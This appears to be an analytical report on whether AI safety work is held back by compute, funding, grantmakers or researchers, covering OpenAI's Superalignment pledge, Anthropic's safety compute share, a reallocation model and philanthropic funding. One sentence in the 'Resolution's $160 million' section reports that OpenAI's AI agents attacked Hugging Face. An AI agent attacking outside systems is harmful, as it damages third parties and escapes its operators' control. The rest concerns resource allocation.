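Open models still need chips to run on, and small safety budgets are hardest to defend when the shortage is of compute, because anyone with enough money can rent chips. Supervisors take years to train, and nobody knows how to produce new ideas on demand. A frontier lab already has chips, and its managers decide who uses them. If the lab's safety team runs short, either the lab cannot afford more compute or its managers have given the chips to someone else.

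### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which would look for ways to control AI far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, a longtime safety researcher. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never received anything close to that. About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for chips. The team had to rely on the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reset every quarter. Researchers could also request "flex" compute for projects that came up between budget meetings, but managers routinely refused the team's requests for that too. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice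 president of research, delivered the refusals, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

The wording of the pledge gave OpenAI a lot of flexibility. One source said nobody told the team whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent at first with most of it in the final year. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when Kahn's story appeared. In a later letter, OpenAI said the commitment was to AI safety rather than to Superalignment. It may still be keeping that version, which runs until July 2027, but as far as public documents show, it has never reported how much compute it has counted towards the total.

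"To date" also made the promise smaller than it sounds, because it fixed the amount at a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company's compute has doubled every year since, then 20 percent of the 2023 stock was 10 percent of the total by mid-2024 and 2.5 percent by mid-2026. The promised amount was therefore the largest share of OpenAI's compute in the first year, when the team was asking for chips.

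Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that its research was getting harder to do. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into the company's other research (Goldman, 2024).

Five of Kahn's sources supported Leike's account. They said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If the five are right, a scarcity of chips can't fully explain the shortage, because the team's supply depended partly on its influence within the company.

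Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and replied that safety work must keep increasing to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted to give more weight to testing models already in development than to theories about controlling future ones. So they may have refused the compute partly because they expected little from the research, which would be a judgement about returns rather than indifference to risk. But less than a year earlier, OpenAI had told the public that this research was vital.

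The case counts against the view that safety research lacks only people and ideas. The team had about 25 people when it closed. It had published experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, and one source said it had more ambitious ideas that it lacked the compute to try. But Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have been angry with the company. Nobody has published the team's actual compute allocation, and it is not known how often managers refused requests from other teams.

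### Safety compute in 2025 and 2026

No lab seems to have published a figure for safety compute in 2025. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development compute during one week in July 2026. AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent that week, according to EconoTimes, though some of that work may also count as safety.

Anthropic chose to measure compute because it shows where a developer is putting its effort and is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Anthropic also warned that safety's share of compute does not measure the company's whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). That is a fair point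 about comparisons with capability research, but it does not show whether Anthropic's safety researchers would use more compute if they had it.

Six percent of research and development compute can still be a lot of money. By Gan's reading of Anthropic's October share filing, the company's compute and infrastructure expense was $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If research and development took between half and three-quarters of that, 6 percent of it would be roughly $170 million to $250 million a quarter, or $0.7 billion to $1 billion a year. This estimate is rough because it applies one week's share to a different quarter's spending. Even so, it suggests that Anthropic's safety spending today is not "near-zero", even before counting salaries.

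Similar estimates for the other labs are impossible. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, but they don't separate safety from the rest. Governments haven't required a minimum amount of compute for safety research either. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment but, Gan notes, sets aside no compute for safety research.

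### Gan's model of moving compute to safety

Gan's model of compute allocation covers 18 months at one lab, from the point where AI can automate coding to the point where it outperforms top human experts. The lab's compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes that at "full speed" the lab gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Safety therefore gets about 9 percent of all research compute, somewhat more than Anthropic's share in the one week it reported.

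The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its chance of happening in any month, if it hasn't happened yet, is called the hazard:

hazard = (danger from using the current model + danger from making it stronger) × e^(−S)

S, the stock of safety knowledge, starts at zero and grows as the lab does safety research. Each additional 0.69 units of S halves the hazard in every later month, so knowledge gained in the second month protects the lab for much longer than knowledge gained in the seventeenth. H is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed that probability is 75 percent, a figure Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

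A regulator then moves compute from customers to safety. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the service they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months of average service. Capability research keeps its 50 percent in all the plans below, so new capabilities arrive on the same dates.

| Plan | Safety's share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
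| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75.0% |
| Constant increase | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| One change of share | 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Up to twelve different shares | More than a third at first, falling to 5% | 51.0% |

The last two plans do better because they spend the compute early. Early knowledge reduces nearly all the danger still to come, and customers give up less because the lab's models are weaker and its total compute is smaller. But in the third plan, safety keeps its larger share for the first 30 percent of the climb in capability, which takes about 12 of the 18 months by Gan's formula. Customers' share falls to 24 percent for all of that time.

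The fall from 25 to 14 percent is the same result with a lower starting risk. Whether the lab starts at 25 or 75 percent, the best plan cuts total hazard by just under half. The fall from 75 percent is larger in percentage points only because the starting risk is higher.

### The returns in the model are assumptions

Gan had no measurement of what safety research achieves, so he had to choose a value for its productivity. He started from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a much more cautious regime would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. He interpreted this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continued with its usual 5 percent, and calculated how productive the research would have to be to achieve it.

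The answer is very productive. One year of ordinary safety work in the model reduces all later danger by about 64 percent.

Gan tests lower values for the productivity of safety research, keeping the underlying danger the same and the lab's safety share constant at 14.5 percent. With the original productivity, this larger share cuts total hazard by about 37 percent compared with full speed. If safety research is only a quarter as productive, the cut is about 12 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls only from 97.9 to 96.8 percent. Extra compute still helps when safety research is much less productive, but not nearly enough to make the lab safe.

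The baseline also assumes that the danger ends after 18 months, perhaps because AI systems that people can still control help to align their successors. If the danger from using the strongest model instead stays at its final level, falling only as safety knowledge grows, the probability of catastrophe is 99.98 percent at full speed and 99.25 percent with the extra safety compute.

### What Anthropic's filing says about its chips

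In the model, a lab can freely move compute between uses, and Anthropic describes its own compute in much the same way. In its filing, as quoted by Gan, the company calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic also states in the filing that demand for compute has historically exceeded what it had available.

Most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers, who accounted for at most 38 percent of it in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest covered free users, internal use and safety work as well as capability research.

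Anthropic also calls itself "first and foremost a research lab" and says its strategy puts frontier research first. Gan infers that the company sells less computing than customers would buy to keep more for research. If he is right, it already turns down revenue to reserve compute for research, and it could do the same for safety.

The filing affects Gan's advice about where the extra safety compute should come from. In his baseline, where customers make a small sacrifice, it is better to take the compute from them if they can use all the chips that capability research will eventually free up. Once capability research has more than about 64 percent of compute, it is better to take some from capability research, whatever customers can use later. Anthropic's 73 percent is above that level, although its true share for capability research could be below it.

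Taking compute from capability research slows progress only a little in the model, because progress depends on the square root of compute. If the lab cut capability research's share from 50 to 45 percent and gave the difference to safety, safety's share would double and the 18-month period would last about 18 days longer. A lab that fears a rival will overtake it might still object to that delay. The delay could also be larger in real research, and the square root is another of Gan's assumptions. But a leader who believed the safety research worked and put the odds of catastrophe at 25 percent would need a strong reason to refuse the trade.

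### Are chips scarce for everyone?

A defender can reply that compute is scarce across the industry, so money can't quickly buy more of it. Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year contracts, long before using it. The company's $131 billion in cash looks much less like spare money beside the roughly $800 billion of commitments that Mowshowitz counts. One percent of those commitments is $8 billion, so even a small increase in safety's share is expensive.

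Scarcity is a good explanation of why a lab has no more chips in total, but it does little to explain how the lab divides the ones it has. In a week when Anthropic used 6 percent of its research compute for safety, it chose to give the other 94 percent to other projects, all of which were competing for the same scarce chips.

Growth in total compute makes it easier to give safety a larger share. Gan reports that Anthropic's compute spending quadrupled between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, which means it doubled about every six months. Suppose a lab has 100 units of research compute, 6 of them for safety, and the total rises to 200. The lab could double safety's share to 12 percent, or 24 units, while everything else grew from 94 units to 176. Managers could do this by giving safety a larger share of the new compute, without taking any from existing projects.

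Most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, according to the research group Epoch AI. It estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts often use as a common unit. A lab that needed more compute for safety could try to rent chips from other companies, but they may not want to sell, and the lab might not trust their security with an unreleased model. According to the filing, leased equipment may also turn out to be a poor fit if the company's needs change. Renting these chips would probably cost more than using those the lab already has, but that is a problem of price rather than supply.

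Competition is a stronger reason for a lab to protect capability research. Mowshowitz reads the filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself. A leader who thinks a less careful company would win instead might put capability first out of concern for safety. Even if this argument justifies putting capability first, it does not support the claim that safety has all the compute it could use.

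### Compute without people

The other reply is that compute is useless without researchers who can design experiments and understand the results. Twenty percent of 1.7 million H100s is 340,000, or 13,600 for each member of a team of 25, the size of Superalignment at the end. Nobody could keep that many chips busy with ordinary small experiments. If 200 researchers each kept 500 chips running, they would need about 6 percent of OpenAI's total. A safety team could therefore have a small share of a lab's compute and still have enough, though these numbers only illustrate the scale, since the pledge covered the much smaller stock of 2023.

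How many chips a researcher can use depends on the work. Reading transcripts of a model's behaviour takes very few. Testing whether a different way of training a frontier model would make it more honest may mean repeating much of the training, and a small group could occupy thousands of chips for weeks. If researchers can't run such experiments, they will choose ones that need less compute, and it will then look as if they don't need much.

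For that reason, a lab that waits for its safety researchers to ask for more compute may never find out what they would do with it. It could instead offer a large block of chips for one project and invite proposals from all its safety staff. If none were good, that would support the view that people or ideas are the limit. Compute can also run AI systems that do some of the research, which would make people less of a limit.

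### Researchers outside the labs

For academics and nonprofits, a shortage of compute is mostly a shortage of money. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, a $500,000 grant spent entirely on chips would rent 19 of them for a year. That is enough to study small models and run short experiments on larger ones, but a tiny fraction of what a frontier lab uses.

A donor could change this by giving 1,000 outside researchers 100 chips each for a full year, which would cost about $2.6 billion at the same price. This would not require training or recruiting anyone, though it would help only researchers whose work needs compute. That matters because the claim that the field can absorb only a little money is much easier to defend if money can buy only salaries.

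Some organisations rely on the labs instead. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that AI companies give METR free tokens, the units of text they normally charge for. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

Free tokens cost a lab little beyond the chips they run on, and they let a nonprofit do more work than its donors could pay for. They also make the nonprofit dependent on the lab, which could give it fewer tokens if it disliked a report. METR could reduce that dependence if donors paid for its compute, though it would still need the labs' permission to study unreleased models.

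### How to tell scarcity from low priority

A safety team might have a small share of a lab's compute because it has no use for more, because the lab has no more to give, or because managers prefer other projects. The size of the share alone doesn't show which of these reasons apply, but the lab's internal records could help to separate them.

| Pattern in the records | Most likely limit |
|---|---|
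| Safety teams leave some of their compute unused | People or ideas |
| Safety teams use everything, and managers refuse their requests about as often as other teams' | Chips |
| Managers refuse safety requests much more often than other teams' | Priorities, or doubts about the projects |
| The lab's compute doubles, safety requests rise and safety's allocation stays the same | Priorities, or doubts about the projects |

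Reports about OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 fit the third row best, but Kahn gives no refusal rate for other teams, so the comparison is incomplete. If managers were also turning down most of the capability teams' flex requests, the second row would fit better, though OpenAI would still have to explain why it had promised the compute. For Anthropic, one week's share is not enough to choose a row.

Even with full records, it would be hard to tell whether a lab rejected a safety proposal because of its priorities or because it doubted the project. A manager who rejects a proposal can always say that it was weak. Outside reviewers could compare the rejected safety proposals with the capability projects that got the chips, but they would need a way to weigh a reduction in risk against a better product. The lab leader's stated odds of disaster should matter in that comparison, since a 25 percent chance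 makes even a doubtful safety experiment worth a lot.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a system that would supply some of this evidence. A lab would log all its computing work, recording the chip-hours and, for research, who ran it and with what code and data. It would sort the chip-hours into capability research, other research, service to customers, safeguards and idle time. Every two weeks or so, it would publish each category's share, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capability research, and an independent auditor would check them.

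In an example that Dean and Larsen made up to show the format, 7 percent of compute is idle and only 4 percent goes to research that does not advance capabilities. A real lab that reported similar numbers could hardly blame a shortage of chips for its low safety share. Some idle compute is unavoidable, though, because labs keep spares in case machines fail, and new machines take time to enter service.

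The proposal would also undercount safety work. Dean and Larsen classify anything that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. They think extra auditing could keep errors to about 6 percent when a company is trying hard to mislead. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error could be as large as the entire share a lab devotes to safety.

Their log covers only the computing that took place, so it would omit the experiments that researchers proposed and managers refused, which are what outsiders most need to know about the Superalignment team. To show that its safety researchers have enough compute, a lab could publish how many chip-hours each team requested and received.

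## Why safety money goes unspent

Labs keep their refusals private, but charitable donors have said publicly that they have more money for AI safety than they can give away. This is the best evidence in defence of small safety budgets, because these donors want to spend the money and have no products competing for it. If even they can't find good uses for it, AI safety may have reached its absorptive capacity, the amount of money a field can use well in a given time.

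But donors have left money unspent for different reasons at different times, and for a while they had too little of it.

### From glut to shortage and back

In May 2021 a commenter on the forum LessWrong estimated that donors had $5 billion to $10 billion ready to spend on alignment, and said that every very promising project already had funding. Another reader asked whether this only meant that the problem was hard, in which case donors should fund unpromising projects too. The commenter disagreed, arguing that there are so many possible approaches that picking them at random would almost never help, that bad work drives good researchers away, and that easy money attracts people who only pretend to do the research. The commenter thought there were enough such people to use up the whole $10 billion.

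If that is right, spending more can make the field worse. But some of the money may also have gone unspent because there were too few grantmakers, rather than too few projects worth funding. Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety, lost all three of its technical safety grantmakers in 2021, according to a comment under *New roles on my team*, a 2023 post about jobs there. Colleagues covered parts of the work, but for a time nobody was in charge of all of it.

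The founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave generously to AI safety in 2022, and FTX collapsed that November. By July 2023, grantmakers were telling the alignment researcher John Wentworth that they had more promising applications than they could fund, as he reported in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (Wentworth, 2023). He was relaying casual conversations, but someone from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, confirmed in the comments that the fund needed money.

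Another commenter blamed FTX for the reversal. FTX had funded projects that other donors would have turned down, which drew new people into the field. When it collapsed, it left promised grants unpaid, and those people applied elsewhere. If this account is right, generous funding turned a shortage of projects into a surplus within about two years, which counts against premise 3, the claim that money can't relax the limits quickly. But this is one person's account, public interest in AI was also rising fast, and the same commenter thought FTX had funded some projects that nobody should have funded.

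The shortage also weakens one excuse for the labs, that outside researchers could not have used more money in 2023. Funders were turning away promising applicants that year because they didn't have enough money to support them.

Even then, not every funder was short of money. Open Philanthropy staff told a commenter on Wentworth's post that they had too few qualified people to hand out money fast enough. Someone else pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also raised its standards because less money was available, which sounds more like a shortage of cash. In 2022 it had made 53 safety grants worth over $70 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund made 135 worth about $5 million, so Open Philanthropy's average grant was more than 30 times as large. If a large grant takes about as much work to vet as a small one, established organisations can be offered plenty of money while individuals go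 without.

In the same discussion, one commenter predicted that if a government put $100 billion into alignment, useless projects with alignment in their names would grow to over 90 percent of the field, and the people running them would decide what counted as success. Cancer research wastes money too, but clinical trials eventually show which treatments work, and alignment has no comparable test. The reply was that extra money does stop helping at some point, but that alignment still had fewer researchers than linguistics. Both can be right, so the warning about $100 billion is a poor reason not to spend $1 billion.

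### Coefficient's shortage of grantmakers

Donations have grown enormously since then. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts all giving to the field at around $9 million in 2017. Coefficient, the largest donor, alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and plans to give more than $1 billion in 2026. (80,000 Hours is a careers charity, and Coefficient is its main funder.) This growth suggests that the field can still absorb more money, though nobody has measured how well it uses it.

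Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, argues in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a shortage of grantmakers keeps the total from being higher still. He writes that dozens of donors hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, through gifts and investments, but most of that has to pass through a tiny number of advisers who can vet projects or start new ones. He expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hires one person fewer, that money usually goes unspent for another year.

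Muehlhauser doesn't say how much money is unspent now. The tens of billions are what donors hope to spend over several years, and nobody seems to have published a total for safety money that is available and unspent. There is firm evidence only that the largest funder thinks it could spend faster with more staff.

Coefficient's grantmakers assess incoming proposals, renew and enlarge earlier grants, and create new organisations. To create one, they identify a gap in the field, recruit a founder and help them get started. Coefficient has moved towards creating organisations because it hasn't received good applications for many of the gaps it most wants to fill. Muehlhauser's examples of these gaps include a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialised outside auditors.

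Recruiting founders takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, so Coefficient closed one of its open calls for proposals to free up time for it. Muehlhauser would rather have kept both. At least some potential applicants lost a chance at funding because the staff had no time to read more proposals. Founders are also scarce, but he thinks grantmakers can find more by searching longer, and he says some of the best founders came from outside Coefficient's usual circles.

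### Alexander's five organisations

The writer Scott Alexander was not convinced by Muehlhauser's post. In the comments, he named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well: Palisade, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems; Apollo; METR; MATS; and Tarbell, which supports journalists who cover AI. He also asked whether Coefficient really wanted applicants. He had understood from Julian Hazell, a grantmaker, that the job required about six years of relevant experience, and he had seen charities plead for staff and then reject thousands of clever people.

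Alexander has sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund recruits people who know the field, gives them a month or two to look around, and moves millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. He argued that if this works, Coefficient could do it too, and if grantmaking is too hard to do this way, the fund is doing harm and should stop. He could not see how the fund could be useful while Coefficient was begging for grantmakers and good organisations still had room for more money.

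Muehlhauser replied that Coefficient often hires generalists straight from university, and Hazell said he had not meant that grantmakers must be senior. Muehlhauser declined to discuss the five organisations individually but gave four reasons why a good organisation might still have a funding gap. The right-hand column below is an interpretation of what each reason would mean for an extra $10 million.

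| Why a good organisation still lacks money | What another $10 million might do |
|---|---|
| It wants donors other than Coefficient, whose money is easier to get | A lot, if it comes from someone else |
| It could do some good with the money, but less than Coefficient requires | Less than Coefficient's usual grants |
| Its need is recent, and Coefficient can't reassess every organisation every few months | Possibly a lot |
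| It is waiting for Coefficient to consider a renewal or a larger grant | Possibly a lot |

Only the second row describes diminishing returns, and even there the money does some good. According to 80,000 Hours, Coefficient wants each dollar to help people at least 2,000 times as much as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A project that managed 1,500 times would fail that test, but its return would still be well above zero. A funder with a standard this high may be right to wait for better projects next year, though waiting makes less sense the sooner it expects a catastrophe.

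Muehlhauser added that Alexander might not have heard about a large new grant. Another commenter, Julia Wise, noted that Coefficient had already funded almost all of the five, mostly within the past year. Coefficient was also happy to give generously to many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees, and Muehlhauser knew things about some of the others that made him doubtful. He also expected Coefficient's new staff to spend most of their time on strategy and recruiting founders, whereas the fund, as far as he knew, almost entirely responds to applications.

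This concedes much of Alexander's point. Some existing organisations could use more money now, and Coefficient has decided that its staff's time is better spent on other work than on arranging it. METR's recent fundraising also suggests that he was right about the demand, since it brought in commitments worth seven times what he had proposed. But those commitments come to about $2 million per METR employee, and METR already has trouble hiring, so it may find the money harder to use than to raise.

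### Too few grantmakers, or too high a bar?

Marcus Abramovitch, another reader, guessed that about 1,400 people work full-time on AI safety and that about 50 full-time grantmakers serve them, or one for every 28. If a typical organisation has ten people, each grantmaker would look after fewer than three organisations. Many of the 1,400 work for labs or governments and need no grants, and he expected most renewals to be quick.

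A Coefficient grantmaker answered that 1,400 was probably too low and that Abramovitch had used the wrong ratio anyway, because the relevant number is how many people could work in the field if somebody funded them. The grantmaker added that renewals can take time because grantmakers help organisations hire, revise their plans and expand. Abramovitch replied that if there is plenty of money and little to spend it on, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects themselves.

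A ratio based on money is more informative. If all 50 grantmakers moved $30 million a year, the low end of Muehlhauser's range, they would place $1.5 billion, and at $100 million each they would place $5 billion. That looks like enough for about the present level of giving. To place $10 billion a year, donors would need between 100 and 330 grantmakers. A shortage is therefore much more plausible once the coming money arrives than it is in 2026.

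Several readers suggested that Coefficient lower its standards. One thought its grantmakers were overloaded because they investigate each grant so closely, and asked why it didn't accept less certainty. Hazell, who has since moved from Coefficient to the Astralis Foundation, thought funders had become less demanding over the past year. Lowering standards can only help up to a point, because legal and administrative work rises with the number of grants, even if the grants are small.

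Coefficient's standards for its own staff drew more anger. Muehlhauser said it often hires fewer people than planned because too few applicants meet its standards, which it keeps high partly because managers' time is scarce, much as labs and nonprofits lack senior researchers to supervise juniors. Critics told him to hire more managers. In May Coefficient had extended its deadline because of "insufficient applications", but a commenter later posted a rejection email saying that more than 1,500 people had applied for its grantmaker and generalist jobs. Both statements can be true, since the round included biosecurity jobs and many applicants may have been unsuitable, but the people rejected understandably felt misled.

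Salaries can't justify the high bar for hiring grantmakers. If a grantmaker earns $300,000 and moves $30 million, the salary is 1 percent of the money. If Coefficient paid ten times as much, it would still be only 10 percent. Coefficient could more reasonably worry that a weak grantmaker would fund something harmful or take up a good manager's time. Peter Slattery suggested in the thread that a funder could test that worry by giving many people small budgets and promoting those who choose well. Lightcone Commons, a new platform that has completed one funding round, instead lets donors rely on outside evaluators and split the cost of a project with other donors.

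If the field has a lot of money and few strong applicants, more grantmakers will help only if they can create good projects that would not otherwise exist. Aaron Scher asked whether they can, and had seen no evidence that they could do so reliably. Some accounts from Coefficient grantmakers are encouraging. Catherine Brewer told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who left a major lab and started an organisation with Coefficient's seed money. Both had other offers, and she thinks a slower decision would probably have lost them. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, another Coefficient grantmaker credits a colleague with funding dozens of projects by capable researchers, many of whom would not have worked on AI safety otherwise.

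Grantmakers reported these successes themselves, and nobody has published a matching list of failures. If the successes are typical, though, donors can get new safety work started by first paying people to look for founders.

### Resolution's $160 million

A grant from the summer of 2026 should better test how much money the field can absorb. Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June, wants to find alignment methods that give stronger assurance than current ones, partly by using AI systems to do theoretical research. According to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026), Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient in July, and Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

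Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmed grant. Evidently, a funder with too few grantmakers can still move a very large sum quickly when it finds one organisation to take it. At the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant size in 2022, distributing $160M would have required more than 4,000 grants.

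The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and compute needs. Coefficient was apparently unsure whether a new organisation could use the whole amount, so it made about a third of it conditional. A lab could do the same with its safety teams by approving a large budget and releasing part of it as they hired people or made full use of their chips.

Resolution plans to pay well above what academics and nonprofit researchers usually earn, though it won't match the stock that frontier labs offer. It will also buy compute to run small and medium-sized experiments and AI models that help with the reasoning. Compute makes the money easier to spend because Resolution can buy it without recruiting anyone. A small part of the base will go to other research groups and to shared services for the field.

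It is too early to judge whether Resolution will use the grant well. The field will gain much less if most of its researchers come from other safety organisations. If the $52 million still has not been paid out after two years because Resolution can't find people, that would be better evidence for the defence of small budgets than any number of unfilled vacancies, because a lack of money, compute or willingness to pay could not easily explain the failure to hire.

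An older grant is mildly encouraging. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, which runs on $36 million from Coefficient, was one of two outside groups that OpenAI called in after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Coefficient had helped fund a team with the right skills before anyone knew about the incident.

### Donations from AI wealth

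Donors may soon have far more money to give away. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Berger projects that, if both companies list their shares, AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American giving, which he puts at four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give away $37 billion to $100 billion a year.

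Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at a value of $1.5 trillion. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5 percent of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their stakes. At the listing value, the company's pledge is worth about $75 billion. Before the listing, Pillai's *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* had put it at $48 billion, so the amount depends heavily on the share price.

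These figures cover giving to every cause, and most of the money will probably go to causes other than AI safety. But if 5 percent of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, about twice what Coefficient plans to give in 2026. At Muehlhauser's rates, granting that much would take another 20 to 67 grantmakers, and the field has perhaps 50.

The money could also disappear before anyone spends it. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) begins with the chance that Anthropic, OpenAI and other frontier labs lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. Austin Chen wrote his questions in October for a meeting on AI safety strategy and published them in November with comments from about five people. One commenter asked Claude for the probability, got an answer of 10 percent, and thought the true figure was higher if anything. Chen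 suspects that the established donors Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also have much of their wealth tied up in AI. If so, old and new donors would lose money together. The field has already experienced a sudden loss of donor money, when FTX collapsed.

A 10 percent chance of losing 80 percent lowers the expected value of a donor's shares by 8 percent, which alone is only a modest reason to hurry. Another of Chen's commenters wondered whether a crash would matter much, since safety funding might be worth far less after one. The commenter presumably meant that AI progress would slow and the danger would recede. But slower progress would also leave time for the investments that take longest, such as training new researchers, and the field would have lost the money to pay for them. Donors can reduce that risk by selling some of their shares early, even if they need more time to decide where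 the money should go.

### The labs' own cash

Anthropic holds a lot of cash even for a large company. Mowshowitz reads its share filing as showing $131 billion on hand. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, and the two figures may differ because they count different things. According to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026), Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only companies other than banks that held more cash at the end of June. Anthropic was not using up its reserves to stay in business, since its operations in the first half of 2026 brought in about $3.45 billion more than it spent on them and on equipment.

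Anthropic has good reasons to keep much of this money. Tully counts $630 billion in deals for data centres and equipment, less than Mowshowitz does, and notes that 70 percent of that can't be cancelled. Anthropic must therefore pay about $441 billion regardless of demand, more than three times its cash. Williams warns that the company could struggle to pay if its revenue stops growing fast enough. A careful finance director would hold a large reserve against those bills, whatever the return on safety research.

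Anthropic's bills still don't explain a small safety budget. An extra $1 billion a year for safety would be less than 1 percent of the company's cash and about 0.2 percent of the commitments it can't cancel, which is too little to cause it to miss payments on its data centres.

Labs could also pay for more outside work. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, a global fund for independent researchers. That is less than a twentieth of Resolution's grant. A lab that gives through a fund doesn't need to hire its own grantmakers, because the fund chooses the projects, but the fund would need more grantmakers if the donations became large. Labs can't fund everyone this way, since some organizations, METR for example, won't take their money.

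### Why idle donations and idle cash are different evidence

Coefficient's donors have decided to spend their money on good causes, and AI safety is one of their priorities. When some of that money goes unspent, the reason is probably a shortage of grantmakers, founders or good projects rather than a lack of concern. Unspent money is therefore evidence for premise 2, at least for work outside the labs.

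Anthropic could afford a bigger safety budget with its $131 billion in cash, but we can't tell from the cash whether a bigger budget would achieve anything. The money hasn't been set aside for safety. Anthropic would have the same amount if further safety research were useless, or if it were extremely valuable and managers preferred to spend on something else.

Coefficient's difficulties are also a poor guide to what a lab could do. A grantmaker has to judge strangers, find people willing to start organisations, and wait while they rent offices and recruit staff. A lab manager already knows the researchers, can read their unpublished results, and can give them more chips next week. The lab may still run short of supervisors or ideas, but a shortage of grantmakers doesn't explain the size of its safety teams.

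No lab seems to have reported the corporate equivalent of Coefficient's unspent money, a safety team that ended the year with part of its approved budget left over because it could find nobody to hire and nothing useful to run. OpenAI's Superalignment team instead complained of having too few resources.

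## What hiring limits and closed safety teams show

Even without budget figures, outsiders can sometimes see whom a lab hires, whom it loses and which teams it closes, which allows a rough test of the talent explanation. A lab that is short of safety researchers should hire every qualified person it can find and try hard to keep those it has. If it freezes hiring, caps its safety teams or closes one while qualified people are available, something other than the supply of people is limiting its safety work.

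"Qualified" here means able to do good work with the supervision available. A lab that fails the test may still have a defence if its leaders think alignment is short of ideas, because they would then have no reason to hire more people even when good ones apply. The test can therefore be evidence against a shortage of researchers, but not against the rest of premise 2.

### Headcount caps

The most direct evidence is a short passage in MATS Research's interview study, which also found a shortage of supervisors. MATS Research heard of "larger, well-established organizations" where internal headcount rules prevented growth "when there was clearly capacity to do so".

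Large employers often give each team a fixed number of posts for the year. A safety manager with ten posts who finds an eleventh good researcher has to turn that person away or ask for an exception, even if somebody on the team has time to supervise. The limit is then the number of posts, not a shortage of researchers or supervisors. Approving another post would add a safety researcher at the normal salary.

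MATS does not name these organisations or report how many there were. Some may be labs, but the interviewees also came from government bodies and think tanks. The judgement that a team "clearly" had capacity may have come from a team lead who had just been refused more staff, and most team leads think their team is too small. So the finding shows that headcount caps sometimes hold back safety work, but not that they do so at any particular lab.

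Nobody seems to have reported a freeze or cap on safety hiring at a named frontier lab in 2025 or 2026. This lack of reports is only weak evidence that there were none, because companies rarely announce headcount limits and a cap on one team is unlikely to make the news. A full freeze would be harder to hide, since staff would probably complain to reporters, as they did about compute at OpenAI.

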